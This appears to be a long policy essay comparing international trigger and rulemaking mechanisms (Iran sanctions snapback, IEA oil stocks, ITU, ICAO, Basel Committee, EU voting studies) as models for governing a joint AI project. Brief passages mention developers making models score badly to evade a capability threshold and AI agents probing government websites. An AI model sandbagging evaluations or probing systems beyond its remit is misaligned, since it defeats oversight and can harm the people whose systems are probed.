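In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions through resolution 2231. The countries that had negotiated the deal wanted to be able to restore the sanctions without a permanent member of the Council vetoing the move. So any participant in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously breaking its commitments, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

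A Security Council resolution normally needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States, so Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions. But under resolution 2231, they needed nine votes to stop the old sanctions from returning, and Britain, France or the United States could have vetoed the attempt.

France, Germany and Britain notified the Council on 28 August 2025. They accused Iran of "clear and deliberate" violations and worried about sites inspectors could no longer monitor (Arms Control Association, *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*). On 19 September, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted (Arms Control Association, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). A week later, the Council also rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions until April 2026.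 On 27 September, at 8 p.m. in New York, six old resolutions took effect again, and 43 people and 78 organizations returned to the sanctions list (SunStar, *Iran sanctions reactivated*).

The 30 days also gave both sides time to bargain. Skadden's *UN Iran Sanctions at Risk of ‘Snapping Back’* (2025) explains that the notifying countries could stop the process by informing the Council that they had resolved the issue. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, cooperated with inspectors and dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium, but the two sides reached no agreement.

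The clock sped up only the last part of the decision. Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019, but the European governments waited six years to act. They started the clock 51 days before 18 October 2025 because their power to restore the sanctions would have expired on that date. An expiry date can force governments to make a decision they would rather postpone.

Iran, China and Russia dispute that the sanctions legally returned. Iran's Mission to the UN argues that the Europeans bypassed the deal's dispute procedure, and that the divided votes showed the Council had not accepted their notification. It compares the case to 2020, when the United States tried to restore the sanctions after leaving the deal. According to Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions*, 13 of the Council's 15 members rejected that attempt and UN officials declined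 to carry it out. In 2025, UN officials did restore the list.

The American attempt was weaker because the United States had announced it was no longer a participant. But resolution 2231 assigned nobody to decide whether a notification was valid, so in practice UN officials decided both times. The reversed default also could not make governments enforce sanctions they considered void, and two of those governments were permanent members of the Council.

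A joint AI project could make stopping the default in safety decisions. For example, if a member reported a dangerous result during a training run, the run might have to stop after ten days unless the governing council voted to continue it. This is almost the opposite of a silence procedure, because one member could trigger the halt and the others would have to agree to prevent it.

Such a rule gives a single government a lot of power. If each of ten members independently had a 5 per cent chance of starting the clock without good reason in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40 per cent. If two members had to act together, the chance of an unjustified start would fall to about 9 per cent. Waiting for a second member would take some time in a real emergency, but probably less than a council meeting.

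### Emergency oil stocks

Oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, after Arab producers cut off supplies to some of them. Its members hold emergency stocks. Under the founding agreement, they must restrict demand and share the remaining oil if together they lose, or can expect to lose, at least 7 per cent of their normal oil supply.

After the IEA's secretariat certifies the shortage, a committee has 48 hours to meet and another 48 to report. The governing board then has 48 hours to meet and 48 more to stop the measures, which takes a special majority. If the board does not stop them, members must put them into effect within 15 days. The whole process can therefore take 23 days from certification, even though the measures go ahead by default.

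Members have instead made all their collective stock releases by agreement, without waiting for the 7 per cent trigger. The IEA (2026) counts six:

| Event | Date of event | Decision to release stocks | Days | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf War air campaign | 17 January 1991 | 17 January 1991, under a plan approved on 11 January | 0 | Up to 2.5 million barrels a day, including savings in demand |
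| Hurricane Katrina | 29 August 2005 | 2 September 2005 | 4 | 60 million barrels |
| Uprising in Libya | Mid-February 2011 | 23 June 2011 | About 130 | 60 million barrels |
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 24 February 2022 | 1 March 2022 | 5 | 62.7 million barrels |
| The same invasion | 24 February 2022 | 1 April 2022 | 36 | 120 million barrels |
| War in the Middle East | 28 February 2026 | 11 March 2026 | 11 | 400 million barrels |

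In 2026 the executive director called an extraordinary meeting for 10 March, and all 32 members agreed to the release the next day. Germany, Austria and Japan announced their own releases almost immediately (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By 15 March members had planned to contribute about 412 million barrels, including some extra production, according to the IEA (2026).

Members could agree so quickly because the oil was already in storage. Governments held more than 1.2 billion barrels and required companies to hold another 600 million, so nobody had to find money or wait for a supplier. Members also shared an interest in lower prices. But about 20 million barrels a day had passed through the Strait of Hormuz in 2025, and the war cut exports by more than 90 per cent. The release would replace that loss for only about 22 days.

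The 7 per cent threshold fits an embargo better than it fits these crises. In a world market, a lost cargo raises prices for everyone, even if it was bound for a country outside the IEA. In 2022, members also wanted to act before they knew how much Russian oil they would lose. Discretion let them respond to prices and expectations, but in 2011 it also let them wait four months.

The 1991 plan avoided both problems. War was days away, so members could plan for one particular event and did not need a general definition of an emergency. A joint AI project could do the same before a large training run by agreeing on what it would do if the model is far more capable than expected.

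The project could also hold computing capacity in reserve, but chips hold their value less well than oil. At the rate of improvement Epoch AI reports, a stock of chips bought two years ago would have about 55 per cent of the capacity the same money could buy today. An option to order new chips at short notice would hold its value better, though the supplier would charge for it.

### A convention that begins at a capability threshold

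In Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), MacAskill proposes a trigger on a much larger scale. He expects AI to speed up technological progress until governments face several decades' worth of new problems within months or a few years. When AI crosses a threshold marking the start of this "intelligence explosion", the United States would pause frontier development for a month and host an international convention. Countries that verifiably paused too could send delegates.

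The delegates would draft treaties on subjects including further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the protection of democracy and the rights of digital beings. MacAskill expects the United States to keep the final say, because it would probably not accept the plan otherwise. The United States would gain something from the pause, since rivals included in the negotiations would have less reason to steal its models or attack its data centres.

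MacAskill wants the threshold to fall late enough for politicians to take the danger seriously, but early enough that AI is not yet a catastrophic risk and no country has overwhelming power. Compared with the three older triggers, the proposal relies more on judgement:

| | Pandemic insurance | Iran sanctions | Oil shortage rule | AI convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Cases, deaths, spread and growth | Iran's compliance | Lost oil supply | AI tests, investment and economic data |
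| Threshold | Fixed numbers | A significant breach | 7 per cent | No fixed number |
| Who certifies | A modelling company | Nobody | IEA secretariat, with review by members | A panel of experts |
| Action | Payment | Old sanctions return | Members restrict demand and share oil | A month's pause and a convention |
| How to stop it | No vote | Withdrawal or a Council vote | Special majority | Not specified |

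### What Anthropic learned from its own thresholds

Developers have already tried to tie actions to AI capabilities. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy requiring stricter safeguards if its AI gained certain capabilities, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

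The clearest use of the policy came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards although it had not determined that the model needed them. These safeguards included programs that block dangerous answers about weapons and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. The policy required them if a model had crossed the threshold, or if the company could not show that the model was far enough below it.

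Anthropic could be this cautious because it had started preparing the safeguards before it had a model that might need them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The safeguards were also a fairly small burden. They used some extra computing power and sometimes blocked a harmless question, and the company could remove them if later tests showed they were unnecessary. A month's pause in all frontier development would be a far greater burden, so governments would probably demand stronger evidence before beginning one.

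Such evidence has been hard to get. In February 2026, Anthropic described its preset capability levels as "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Laboratory trials could have provided better evidence, but more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. The pandemic insurance had a similar problem because AIR had to wait for another week of data while the virus spread.

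Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause that month, citing stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The company can still choose to pause. By July 2026 it had published nine versions of the policy in less than three years, five of them since February. Some of the changes made the thresholds clearer, and a developer that could not revise its rules would be stuck with its early mistakes. But other countries can't rely much on a commitment that one company can rewrite alone.

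One current threshold resembles MacAskill's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) treats AI research as dramatically accelerated if progress has doubled in speed, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. If algorithms and computing power together normally improve results in a year as much as a ninefold increase in computation would, then doubled speed, or two years of normal progress in one, is equivalent to an 81-fold (9 × 9) increase.

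METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled shows how hard this would be to certify. The estimate's confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 3 times. METR used a different baseline from the policy's, but even with the right one, an interval that wide would let an honest certifier decide either way. Anthropic (2026) had already acknowledged in February that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold required more subjective judgements than it would like.

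### Who would certify the threshold, and who might evade it

An expert panel could weigh evidence that does not fit a formula. It might have approved money for Ebola in Congo in 2018, as the donors did with their cash. But experts can disagree, as WHO's committee on COVID-19 did. MacAskill does not say who would appoint the panel, how it would vote or what would happen if a government rejected its finding. After the dispute over Iran, the last omission looks the most important.

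The panel would also depend on developers for information, because the models that matter most for the threshold may be unreleased. Anthropic's policy favours having third parties judge whether each developer's case for safety is adequate. A panel with regular access to the information needed for such reviews could recognize that the threshold had been reached sooner than one that met only when benchmark scores rose.

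A developer wanting to avoid a pause could hold back test results or make its models score badly. 凤凰网科技 reports Kaplan's warning that companies could worsen a model's pretraining loss at almost no cost and without making the model weaker. Pretraining loss would also miss much of the progress made by honest companies. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among publicly downloadable models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose about half as fast as at the frontier. If this also holds for the leading private models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of AI progress.

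Computing power is easier to count. Under a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence, governments would monitor training runs above 10²² calculations and prohibit those above 10²⁴ (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, which is 100 times the upper limit. Inspectors could estimate a run's size from the number of chips and how long they were working. But the limit would have to fall over time. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ calculations two years from now will achieve what would take nine times as many today.

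Governments would have their own reasons to dispute the threshold. A country with a short lead would lose much of it in a month and might insist that the explosion had not begun, while a country that was behind might want to declare it early. MacAskill expects the leader to be more than a month ahead, but accepts that the plan might fail if it is not. A reader commented on the Forethought page that a benchmark could give a false alarm. Governments that had stopped their developers because of one might refuse to do so again.

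### Whether a month would be enough

Developers have shown they can tolerate a pause of about this length. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier model by six weeks without a safety incident forcing it to, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026). OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that it paused again in September, after its agents had probed government websites. Each company made its own decisions, and neither was following a threshold it had fixed in advance.

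The delegates would find it much harder to finish in a month. The Security Council restored sanctions on Iran in 30 days because it had written them years earlier, and the IEA's members only had to agree on how much oil to release. MacAskill compares the convention to the founding of the United Nations. The conference that completed the UN Charter in 1945 lasted two months and began with a draft that the great powers had prepared. That conference also dealt with only one treaty, while this convention would cover half a dozen subjects or more.

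MacAskill expects governments and research institutes to do much of the drafting once they know a convention is coming. The delegates would then mostly choose between prepared texts, perhaps with help from AI. They would lose less time if governments had already named them and if the pause began as soon as the panel certified the threshold, as MacAskill suggests for a fast explosion. But national parliaments would still need more than a month to ratify most treaties.

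In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. If that is right, the convention's most urgent task would be to extend the pause. MacAskill allows for an extension, but the American commitment covers only the first month, so developers could resume after that if delegates had not yet agreed to one.

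Governments could reverse that default, as they did for Iran, and continue the pause until a set majority voted to end it. Delegates who wanted more time would not need everyone's agreement, but the United States would be risking its lead for as long as other countries chose. A single automatic extension of one more month would reduce that risk and make the convention about as long as the 1945 conference.

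## How the ITU, ICAO and the Basel Committee update technical rules

Thresholds and definitions that governments agree on in advance go out of date, so some body has to revise them. Three international organizations already do this for other technologies. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, allocates radio frequencies and sets telecommunications standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), also a UN agency, sets safety standards for international flights. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank regulators, writes common standards for banks. They took 18 to 24 months to agree on four rules about flight tracking and cryptoassets. The rules began to apply between one and almost nine years after that.

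### Radio frequencies and the ITU's treaty

The Radio Regulations are a treaty that divides the radio spectrum among uses such as broadcasting, mobile phones and aviation. Governments revise it at world conferences every three to four years, including in 2015, 2019 and 2023. Each conference proposes the agenda for the next one. If conferences are four years apart, it takes two years on average for a new need to get a place on an agenda and another four for governments to make a decision.

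Governments dealt with flight tracking much faster. On 8 March 2014, Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared with 239 people on board. Many airliners already broadcast their position by radio, but over most of the ocean only satellites can receive the signal, and only if other users don't interfere with the frequency. At a conference in South Korea that autumn, the ITU's members added flight tracking to the agenda of the radio conference scheduled for November 2015. The Verge Today reports that the 2015 conference agreed to reserve part of the spectrum for tracking. The decision came 20 months after the disappearance only because a conference was already due. Otherwise the members would have had to call a special one or wait.

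The revised treaty took effect on 1 January 2017. Governments that had signed it applied it provisionally from then, as far as their laws allowed, while they completed formal approval. A government that sends no decision within three years counts as having consented. Under these rules, a delay in one parliament can't block the use of a frequency in other countries.

### ITU standards that pass when nobody objects

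The ITU also publishes technical standards, which it calls Recommendations, on matters such as the connections between telephone exchanges. A country doesn't have to follow them unless it writes them into law, but manufacturers usually do, because their equipment has to work with everyone else's.

Until 1988 the ITU approved these standards only at the end of a four-year study period. Lightwave's *ITU-T accelerates standards process* describes how the time then fell:

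| Period | Typical time to approve a standard |
|---|---|
| Until 1988 | Only at the end of each four-year period |
| 1989–1993 | 2 years |
| 1993–1996 | 18 months |
| 1996–2000 | 9 months |
| Fast procedure created in October 2000 | As little as 10 weeks |

The fast procedure is the alternative approval process. It begins when a study group of experts from governments and companies decides at a meeting that a draft is mature enough, a step called consent. According to ITU, governments and member companies then normally have four weeks to comment, a period known as the "last call". If nobody raises a point of substance, the standard passes. Otherwise, the experts try to resolve the comments and can open a further three-week review. A draft that still causes disagreement goes back to a study group meeting, which may be months away.

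Published figures for ITU approval times are counted from different points. Light Reading's *ITU Speeds Standards Process* gives a minimum of four weeks from the notice of the last call, while Lightwave gives ten weeks from consent. The IT Law Wiki, a weak source for a statistic, puts the average at about eight weeks. All three figures leave out drafting, which can take years. The fast procedure therefore shortens approval but not the time engineers need to agree on a design.

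Standards that might affect policy or regulation take a slower route, which gives governments time to consult at home. This takes about nine months, roughly five times as long as the fast procedure, according to the wiki. The study group has to choose the route early because, according to a draft of the rules from the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT, 2020), nobody can reconsider the choice once the last call has begun. If engineers treat a standard for identifying users on a network as purely technical, and a government realizes in the third week of the last call that it would make surveillance easier, the government can still comment but can't move the standard to the slower route.

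The rules also discourage frequent changes. According to a 2023 ITU text, members should normally wait at least two years before changing what they agreed in a standard, unless they are correcting a significant error or adding to the original agreement. Manufacturers can then build equipment without worrying that the specification will soon change. The current edition of the procedure, which ITU issued in January 2024, clarifies some deadlines but does not change the process.

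### Aircraft tracking after flight MH370

ICAO responded to the loss of MH370 with a special meeting in May 2014. A safety conference in February 2015 recommended that airlines track their aircraft at least every 15 minutes, and ICAO's Council, a body of elected member states, adopted this as a standard in November 2015. By then the European Union had said it would require tracking from 2018.

ICAO's 15-minute position reporting standard became effective in March 2016 and applicable on 8 November 2018, according to AIN's *ICAO Adopts 15-min. Interval Position Reporting* (2015). "Effective" means the rule was final for governments, and "applicable" means airlines had to follow it. Airlines had three years from adoption to prepare, and Aviation Today (2018) reports that most major airlines could already comply by the deadline.

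The requirement applies to aircraft that weigh more than 45,500 kilograms at take-off and have more than 19 seats, in areas where air traffic controllers receive an aircraft's position less often than every 15 minutes (OPSGROUP's *Can you track your aircraft every 15 minutes?* (2018)). ICAO only recommends tracking for lighter aircraft, down to a threshold that AIN gives as 59,000 pounds, or about 27,000 kilograms. The recommendation let the Council cover these aircraft without first persuading every government to regulate them.

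ICAO can adopt a standard without every government's agreement. Its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, requires two thirds of the Council to vote in favour. The standard then goes to all 193 member states, which have at least three months to respond, and it becomes effective unless a majority of them register disapproval. If each state independently had a 5 per cent chance of objecting, about ten would object to a typical proposal, far short of the 97 needed to stop it. If a single objection could block a proposal, only about one in 20,000 would pass.

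A government that can't or won't follow a standard can also file a difference, which means notifying ICAO of how its own rules depart from the standard. If it doesn't intend to change those rules, it does this within 60 days of the standard's adoption. ICAO then informs the other members, and the standard still applies everywhere else. A country with a few old aircraft and no money for new equipment therefore has little reason to fight a proposal that it can decline.

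Because of this flexibility, pilots and airlines have to know which countries differ from the standards and how. Governments also sometimes fail to apply a standard and don't report it, so the published differences understate the real ones. ICAO's recognition rules limit how much a government can gain by opting out. Members have to recognize one another's aircraft and pilot certificates only if the issuing country meets ICAO's minimum standards, so if a country falls too far below them, its airlines risk losing access to foreign airports.

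Position reports every 15 minutes still leave a large area to search. An airliner flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 225 kilometres between two reports, and a circle of that radius contains about 159,000 square kilometres. With a report every minute, the distance falls to 15 kilometres and the area to about 700 square kilometres.

On 2 March 2016 ICAO's Council therefore adopted a second amendment, requiring new aircraft to send their position automatically at least once a minute when in distress. ICAO (2020) gives 10 November 2016 as the date the amendment became applicable, but the distress requirement was not due to begin until 1 January 2021. In November 2018 ICAO was still working out the technical details, according to Aviation Today. ICAO later postponed the requirement to January 2025, nearly 11 years after MH370 disappeared.

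The Council could agree on the distress rule just four months after the tracking rule, partly because the distress rule left the hard engineering for later. Governments had also had an earlier warning, when an Air France airliner crashed in the Atlantic in June 2009. After MH370, some critics argued that regulators should have introduced better tracking after the Air France crash. The 15-minute rule began to apply four years and eight months after MH370 disappeared, and more than nine years after the 2009 crash.

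### Banks' holdings of cryptoassets

The Basel Committee has "no formal supranational authority" (Basel Committee, 2025), so its standards are not law, and it relies on members to write them into their own rules. It seeks approval for major decisions from an oversight body of central bank governors and heads of supervision.

In June 2021 the Basel Committee first consulted the public on how much capital banks should hold against cryptoassets such as bitcoin. Capital is money from shareholders and retained profits that can absorb losses. Many respondents objected to the proposal, and the committee held a second consultation in June 2022, according to its *Prudential treatment of cryptoasset exposures*. The committee's oversight body endorsed the standard that December, 18 months after the first consultation.

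Banks have to sort cryptoassets by risk and keep checking that each is in the right group, under the version of the standard published by the Basel Committee (2024). To calculate the capital it needs, a bank multiplies the value of an asset by a risk weight and then by a minimum ratio of 8 per cent. The riskiest cryptoassets have a risk weight of 1,250 per cent. For a holding of €1 million, this gives

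€1 million × 12.5 × 0.08 = €1 million.

The bank must therefore cover the whole holding with its own capital. An ordinary company loan with a risk weight of 100 per cent would need only €80,000.

Members originally had until 1 January 2025 to apply the standard, according to *BIS* (2022), a note from the law firm CMS. The oversight body later gave them another year. In July 2024 the committee published amendments clarifying which stablecoins (cryptoassets designed to hold a steady value) could qualify for lighter treatment. At the same time, it finished a related standard on what banks must disclose. Both were due to apply from 1 January 2026, Finextra's *Basel Committee publishes final disclosure framework for banks' cryptoasset exposures* reports. The committee finished the disclosure standard only nine months after the October 2023 consultation, according to its *Disclosure of cryptoasset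 exposures*.

In 2025, financial trade groups asked the committee to pause and revise the standard. They called its capital requirements "excessively conservative and overly punitive", according to Investment Executive's *Basel Committee to accelerate crypto review*. On 19 November, six weeks before the standard was due to apply, the committee agreed to speed up a review of parts of it, citing recent market developments.

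The review has been slow. The Basel Committee (2026) noted progress in February and promised an update later in the year. The oversight body endorsed the review in March, and in April the World Federation of Exchanges, whose members run financial markets, urged the committee to consider the benefits of recording assets as digital tokens (WFE, 2026). In May the Basel Committee (2026) again noted progress and promised an update. Alves (2026) reports in *Comité de Basileia reforça vigilância sobre inteligência artificial e risco das criptomoedas* that the September meeting produced no concrete changes either. AiSeek's summary of the November meeting, *Basel Committee Agrees to Targeted Consultation on Liquidity Principles* (2026), does not list cryptoassets among the main items.

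The committee met four times in the year after it agreed to hurry, so its calendar can't explain the delay. At the same November 2025 meeting, it decided to consult on a standard for publishing banks' risk data in a machine-readable format, and by September 2026 it expected to publish the final version before the end of the year. Much of the difference in speed probably arises because few people have a strong reason to oppose readable data, whereas a change in capital requirements could decide whether banks enter a whole market.

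The same committee took ten months to go from a general discussion of AI to a decision to review its loss categories. In November 2025 members discussed how banks use AI. In May 2026 they noted that malicious use of frontier models might greatly change the speed and scale of cyber incidents, and agreed to keep monitoring. In September they decided to review whether their categories for operational losses, such as losses from fraud or computer failures, still suit cyberattacks and AI systems.

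### How voluntary standards can weaken

Member jurisdictions can take years to apply rules after the Basel Committee agrees on them. The committee finished the last major part of Basel III, the bank rules it developed after the 2008 financial crisis, in December 2017. More than eight years later, about 75 per cent of its member jurisdictions had applied the outstanding reforms or were about to, according to the committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026).

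The United States was among those that had not finished. Its regulators proposed rules in 2023, then withdrew them and issued a new proposal in March 2026 (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). The new proposal has no deadline for banks to comply. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, report that banks' risk departments will struggle to get the staff and money to prepare without one.

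Delay in one country can also weaken the rule in others. In May 2026 the European Commission was planning permanent changes to the EU's version of the Basel rules on trading risk, to keep European banks on equal terms with American ones (Wilkes 2026, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*). A bank may gain business if its government is slow to adopt a strict capital rule, whereas an airline may lose routes if its government ignores ICAO's standards.

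### Time to agree and time to apply

The four traced rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Starting point | Agreed | Applicable from | Months to agree | Further months until applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU frequency for flight tracking | March 2014 | November 2015 | January 2017 | 20 | 13 |
| ICAO position reports every 15 minutes | March 2014 | November 2015 | November 2018 | 20 | 36 |
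| ICAO distress reports every minute | March 2014 | March 2016 | January 2025, originally 2021 | 24 | 106 |
| Basel standard on cryptoassets | June 2021 | December 2022 | January 2026, originally 2025 | 18 | 36 |

The Basel figure counts from the first consultation rather than from when the problem arose, so it understates how long the committee took. Even by that count, the committee's non-binding standard took nearly as long to agree as ICAO's binding ones. Committee members bargain hard over the text because they know their banks will probably have to follow it. Making a standard non-binding mainly saves the time a treaty would need for ratification, and some of that saving is lost when each country writes its own version.

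Letting governments opt out and treating silence as acceptance also save time, because a few reluctant governments cannot hold up the rest. ICAO's tracking standard became final about four months after adoption, and no parliament had to vote on it first. But a government that says nothing may not have prepared to comply. It may lack the inspectors to check its airlines, or may not have read the proposal closely.

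Users of provisional rules carry some of the risk. A company could build a satellite receiver for the new aviation frequency while governments were still completing their formal approval, but the company would depend on them to follow through. The Basel Committee also marked parts of its cryptoasset standard for monitoring and review, which let it adopt the standard in 2022 without settling every question. Banks then had to decide whether to build systems for requirements that might change within a year or two.

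The remaining three years or more of delay often give companies time to prepare. Aircraft makers have to design and certify new equipment, and forcing them to do it in a few months could be dangerous. ICAO could have applied the 15-minute rule earlier, since most large airlines were ready, but the distress rule depended on technology that was not ready.

### Rules for a joint AI project, and decisions in running one

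A joint AI project would need similar technical rules, for example on how members test models, report incidents and protect model weights. Its members could put these rules in annexes that a qualified majority could amend, as ICAO does, to avoid renegotiating the founding treaty for every change. A fast procedure like the ITU's would suit reporting formats or test methods that no government feels strongly about.

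Opt-outs would work badly for security, because one weak site endangers everyone who relies on the same secret. Suppose ten members each hold a full copy of a model's weights, and each site has an independent 1 per cent chance of theft in a year. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. If one member opts out of the security standard and its own risk rises to 10 per cent, the total nearly doubles to 1 − (0.99⁹ × 0.9), or 17.8 per cent. MacAskill's proposal to give each founding member only an encrypted share would reduce this problem, because a thief would need several shares.

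The ITU's two-year guideline would also be too slow for some AI rules, such as a limit on the computing power used in training, which has to fall as algorithms improve. Members could avoid constant renegotiation by writing a yearly reduction into the limit.

A late technical rule can still be valuable. The 15-minute tracking standard came too late for the passengers of MH370, but since November 2018 it has applied to every long ocean flight by a large airliner, except where governments have opted out. Airlines could also start tracking their aircraft before they had to. More generally, some of the people who run a system may already be doing what a rule will require before it applies.

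An organisation that operates a laboratory has nobody else to keep the work going while its members debate. If a training run produces a dangerous result, the run either continues or stops during the debate. If the members cannot decide what to train next, the cluster sits idle and its chips become outdated. At the rate of improvement Epoch AI reports, the same computing capacity costs about 26 per cent less after a year, so a $3 billion cluster loses roughly $2 million in replacement value a day. The operator also has to deal with a power failure when it happens, whereas states can file a difference from a technical rule or set a date three years away for applying it.

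## What statistical studies find about decision speed

Political scientists have compared thousands of EU laws, and a smaller number of crisis responses by other international organizations, to estimate how much a voting rule or an extra member usually delays a decision. A single case cannot show this because cases differ in many ways at once. The EU studies mostly find that majority voting speeds up decisions, while disagreement among governments and a larger role for the European Parliament slow them down. Their estimates of these effects vary widely, and their findings conflict on whether adding members slows decisions at all.

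### Measuring waits that have not ended

Researchers usually measure decision speed by counting the days from when the European Commission proposes a law to when the law is adopted. Some proposals are still pending when data collection ends. Leaving them out makes decisions look faster than they are, because slow proposals are the most likely to be unfinished.

In the first four and a half years of the European Parliament's 2019–24 term, laws agreed at first reading, the earliest stage at which Parliament and the Council can agree, took 15 months on average, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Co-decision procedure* (2024). The average for the full term was 17 months, according to the Service's *average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024), because the laws that finished in the last few months were slow enough to raise it.

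Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, keeps unfinished cases in the calculation. It estimates a hazard rate, which here means the chance that the Council will adopt a pending proposal in the next month. Suppose that this chance is 5 per cent for 100 proposals that need unanimity and 20 per cent for 100 that need only a majority. The true average waits are 20 months and 5 months. A researcher who looks after a year would find roughly this:

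| | Unanimity | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals adopted within 12 months | 46 | 93 |
| Average wait of those adopted | 5.9 months | 4.1 months |
| Months that all 100 had spent pending, added together | 919 | 466 |
| Adoptions divided by months pending | 5% | 20% |

The averages for adopted proposals show little of the fourfold difference. Dividing each group's adoptions by the total months its proposals spent pending gives two adoption rates that show the full difference. Their ratio, here 4, is the hazard ratio.

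Hazard rates change over time, usually rising at first and then falling as the remaining proposals stall. Some researchers use a Cox model, which estimates hazard ratios and, in its basic form, assumes that these ratios stay constant while a proposal is pending. Others use a log-logistic model, which estimates the percentage by which a factor lengthens or shortens the wait.

Neither method includes laws that the Commission never proposed because it expected a government to veto them. Suppose that under unanimity the Commission proposes only 60 easy laws, which take four months each. Under majority voting it also proposes 40 difficult ones, which take 14 months each. The average time rises from four months to eight, even though none of the easy laws takes longer and governments have agreed on 40 more laws.

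### Majority voting and Parliament's role

Majority voting should save time because fewer governments can hold out for concessions. *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union* (Schulz and König, 2000) illustrates this with a council of seven members, numbered by their position on a single scale. Under unanimity, the council can't change an existing policy that lies between members 1 and 7, because a move in either direction would make someone worse off. If five votes are enough, only policies between members 3 and 5 can't be changed. Supporters of a change can sometimes win the last vote they need by conceding on another issue, but that bargaining takes time.

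Schulz and König studied 5,183 proposals for binding EU laws from 1984 to 1994. The median wait for a decision was 156 days, but some decisions took far longer. One, on exemptions from value-added tax, took 3,626 days, or almost ten years. After adjusting for policy area, type of law and year, they estimated that proposals requiring unanimity took 4.8 times as long as those requiring a qualified majority, which was then about five sevenths of the governments' weighted votes. Giving Parliament a formal role added 286 per cent to the wait, but only 7 per cent of the proposals gave it one.

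In the unadjusted data, majority voting had an advantage only in the first 300 days. After that, proposals still pending were about equally likely to be adopted under either rule. Majority voting seems to have helped most with laws that nearly all governments were ready to accept, and much less with those already stuck.

*In the Shadow of the Vote?* (Golub, 1999) covers only directives, which set goals that each EU country must write into its own law. It models the time taken to decide on 1,141 directives proposed from 1974 to 1995. In the 1970s, majority voting cut the wait by 74 per cent. After Margaret Thatcher became British prime minister in 1979 and began a long dispute over the EU's finances, the reduction shrank to 13 per cent. A procedure introduced in 1987, which let the European Parliament propose amendments that governments could not easily overturn, lengthened the wait by 147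 per cent. The version that took effect in 1993, which let Parliament reject a law, lengthened it by 174 per cent.

### Why Golub and König disagree

Golub's estimates imply that decisions by unanimity took 3.9 times as long as those by majority voting before Thatcher and 1.15 times as long afterwards. Schulz and König's figure of 4.8 covers 1984 to 1994, so the estimates differ most for the years that both studies cover.

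The estimated effect of the 1987 reform, which extended majority voting and strengthened Parliament, differs between studies. Multiplying Schulz and König's two estimates suggests that a proposal affected by both changes would take about 20 per cent less time than before, whereas Golub's estimates for the period after 1979 suggest it would take about twice as long.

The type of law probably explains part of the difference. Directives made up less than a fifth of EU legislation, and more than two thirds of Schulz and König's proposals concerned farming or trade. Schulz and König allow for directives taking longer than other laws, but they assume that majority voting shortens the wait by the same proportion for all of them. If majority voting mainly sped up regulations on matters like farm prices and customs duties, both estimates could be roughly right for the laws they describe.

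Golub argued that directives were the better test because regulations were often routine. In response, König (2008), in *Analysing the Process of EU Legislative Decision-Making*, counted the proposals that ministers had discussed rather than approved without debate. Between 1987 and 1993 they discussed 16 per cent of regulations (362) and 27 per cent of directives (129). From 1995 to 1999 they discussed 17 per cent of regulations and 10 per cent of directives, so directives were not consistently the more contentious type.

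König also objected to Golub's measure of disagreement. Golub's variable marks every proposal made since 1979, so it captures Thatcher's arrival but also anything else that changed that year. König instead estimated governments' positions from their political programmes. On this measure, Thatcher's government was seldom at the extreme on trade or farming, though it was on the internal market. In a study of all Commission proposals from 1984 to 1999, König (2007) found that decisions took longer when governments' positions were further apart. Majority voting still sped up decisions, but Parliament's involvement now delayed them only modestly.

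Results also depend on the choice of statistical model. Golub (2007), in *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making*, criticized the methods of four earlier studies and applied a Cox model to a larger set of directives. Majority voting again sped up decisions, while a stronger Parliament and extreme disagreement slowed them down. Later that year, Golub and Steunenberg re-analysed the data and let the effects vary with how long a proposal had been pending. As König reports, they found that for the first eight months, Parliament's power to amend slowed proposals more than majority voting sped them up. The two effects cancelled out over the next eight months, and majority voting had the larger effect after that. The Thatcher effect reversed, and appeared to speed laws up.

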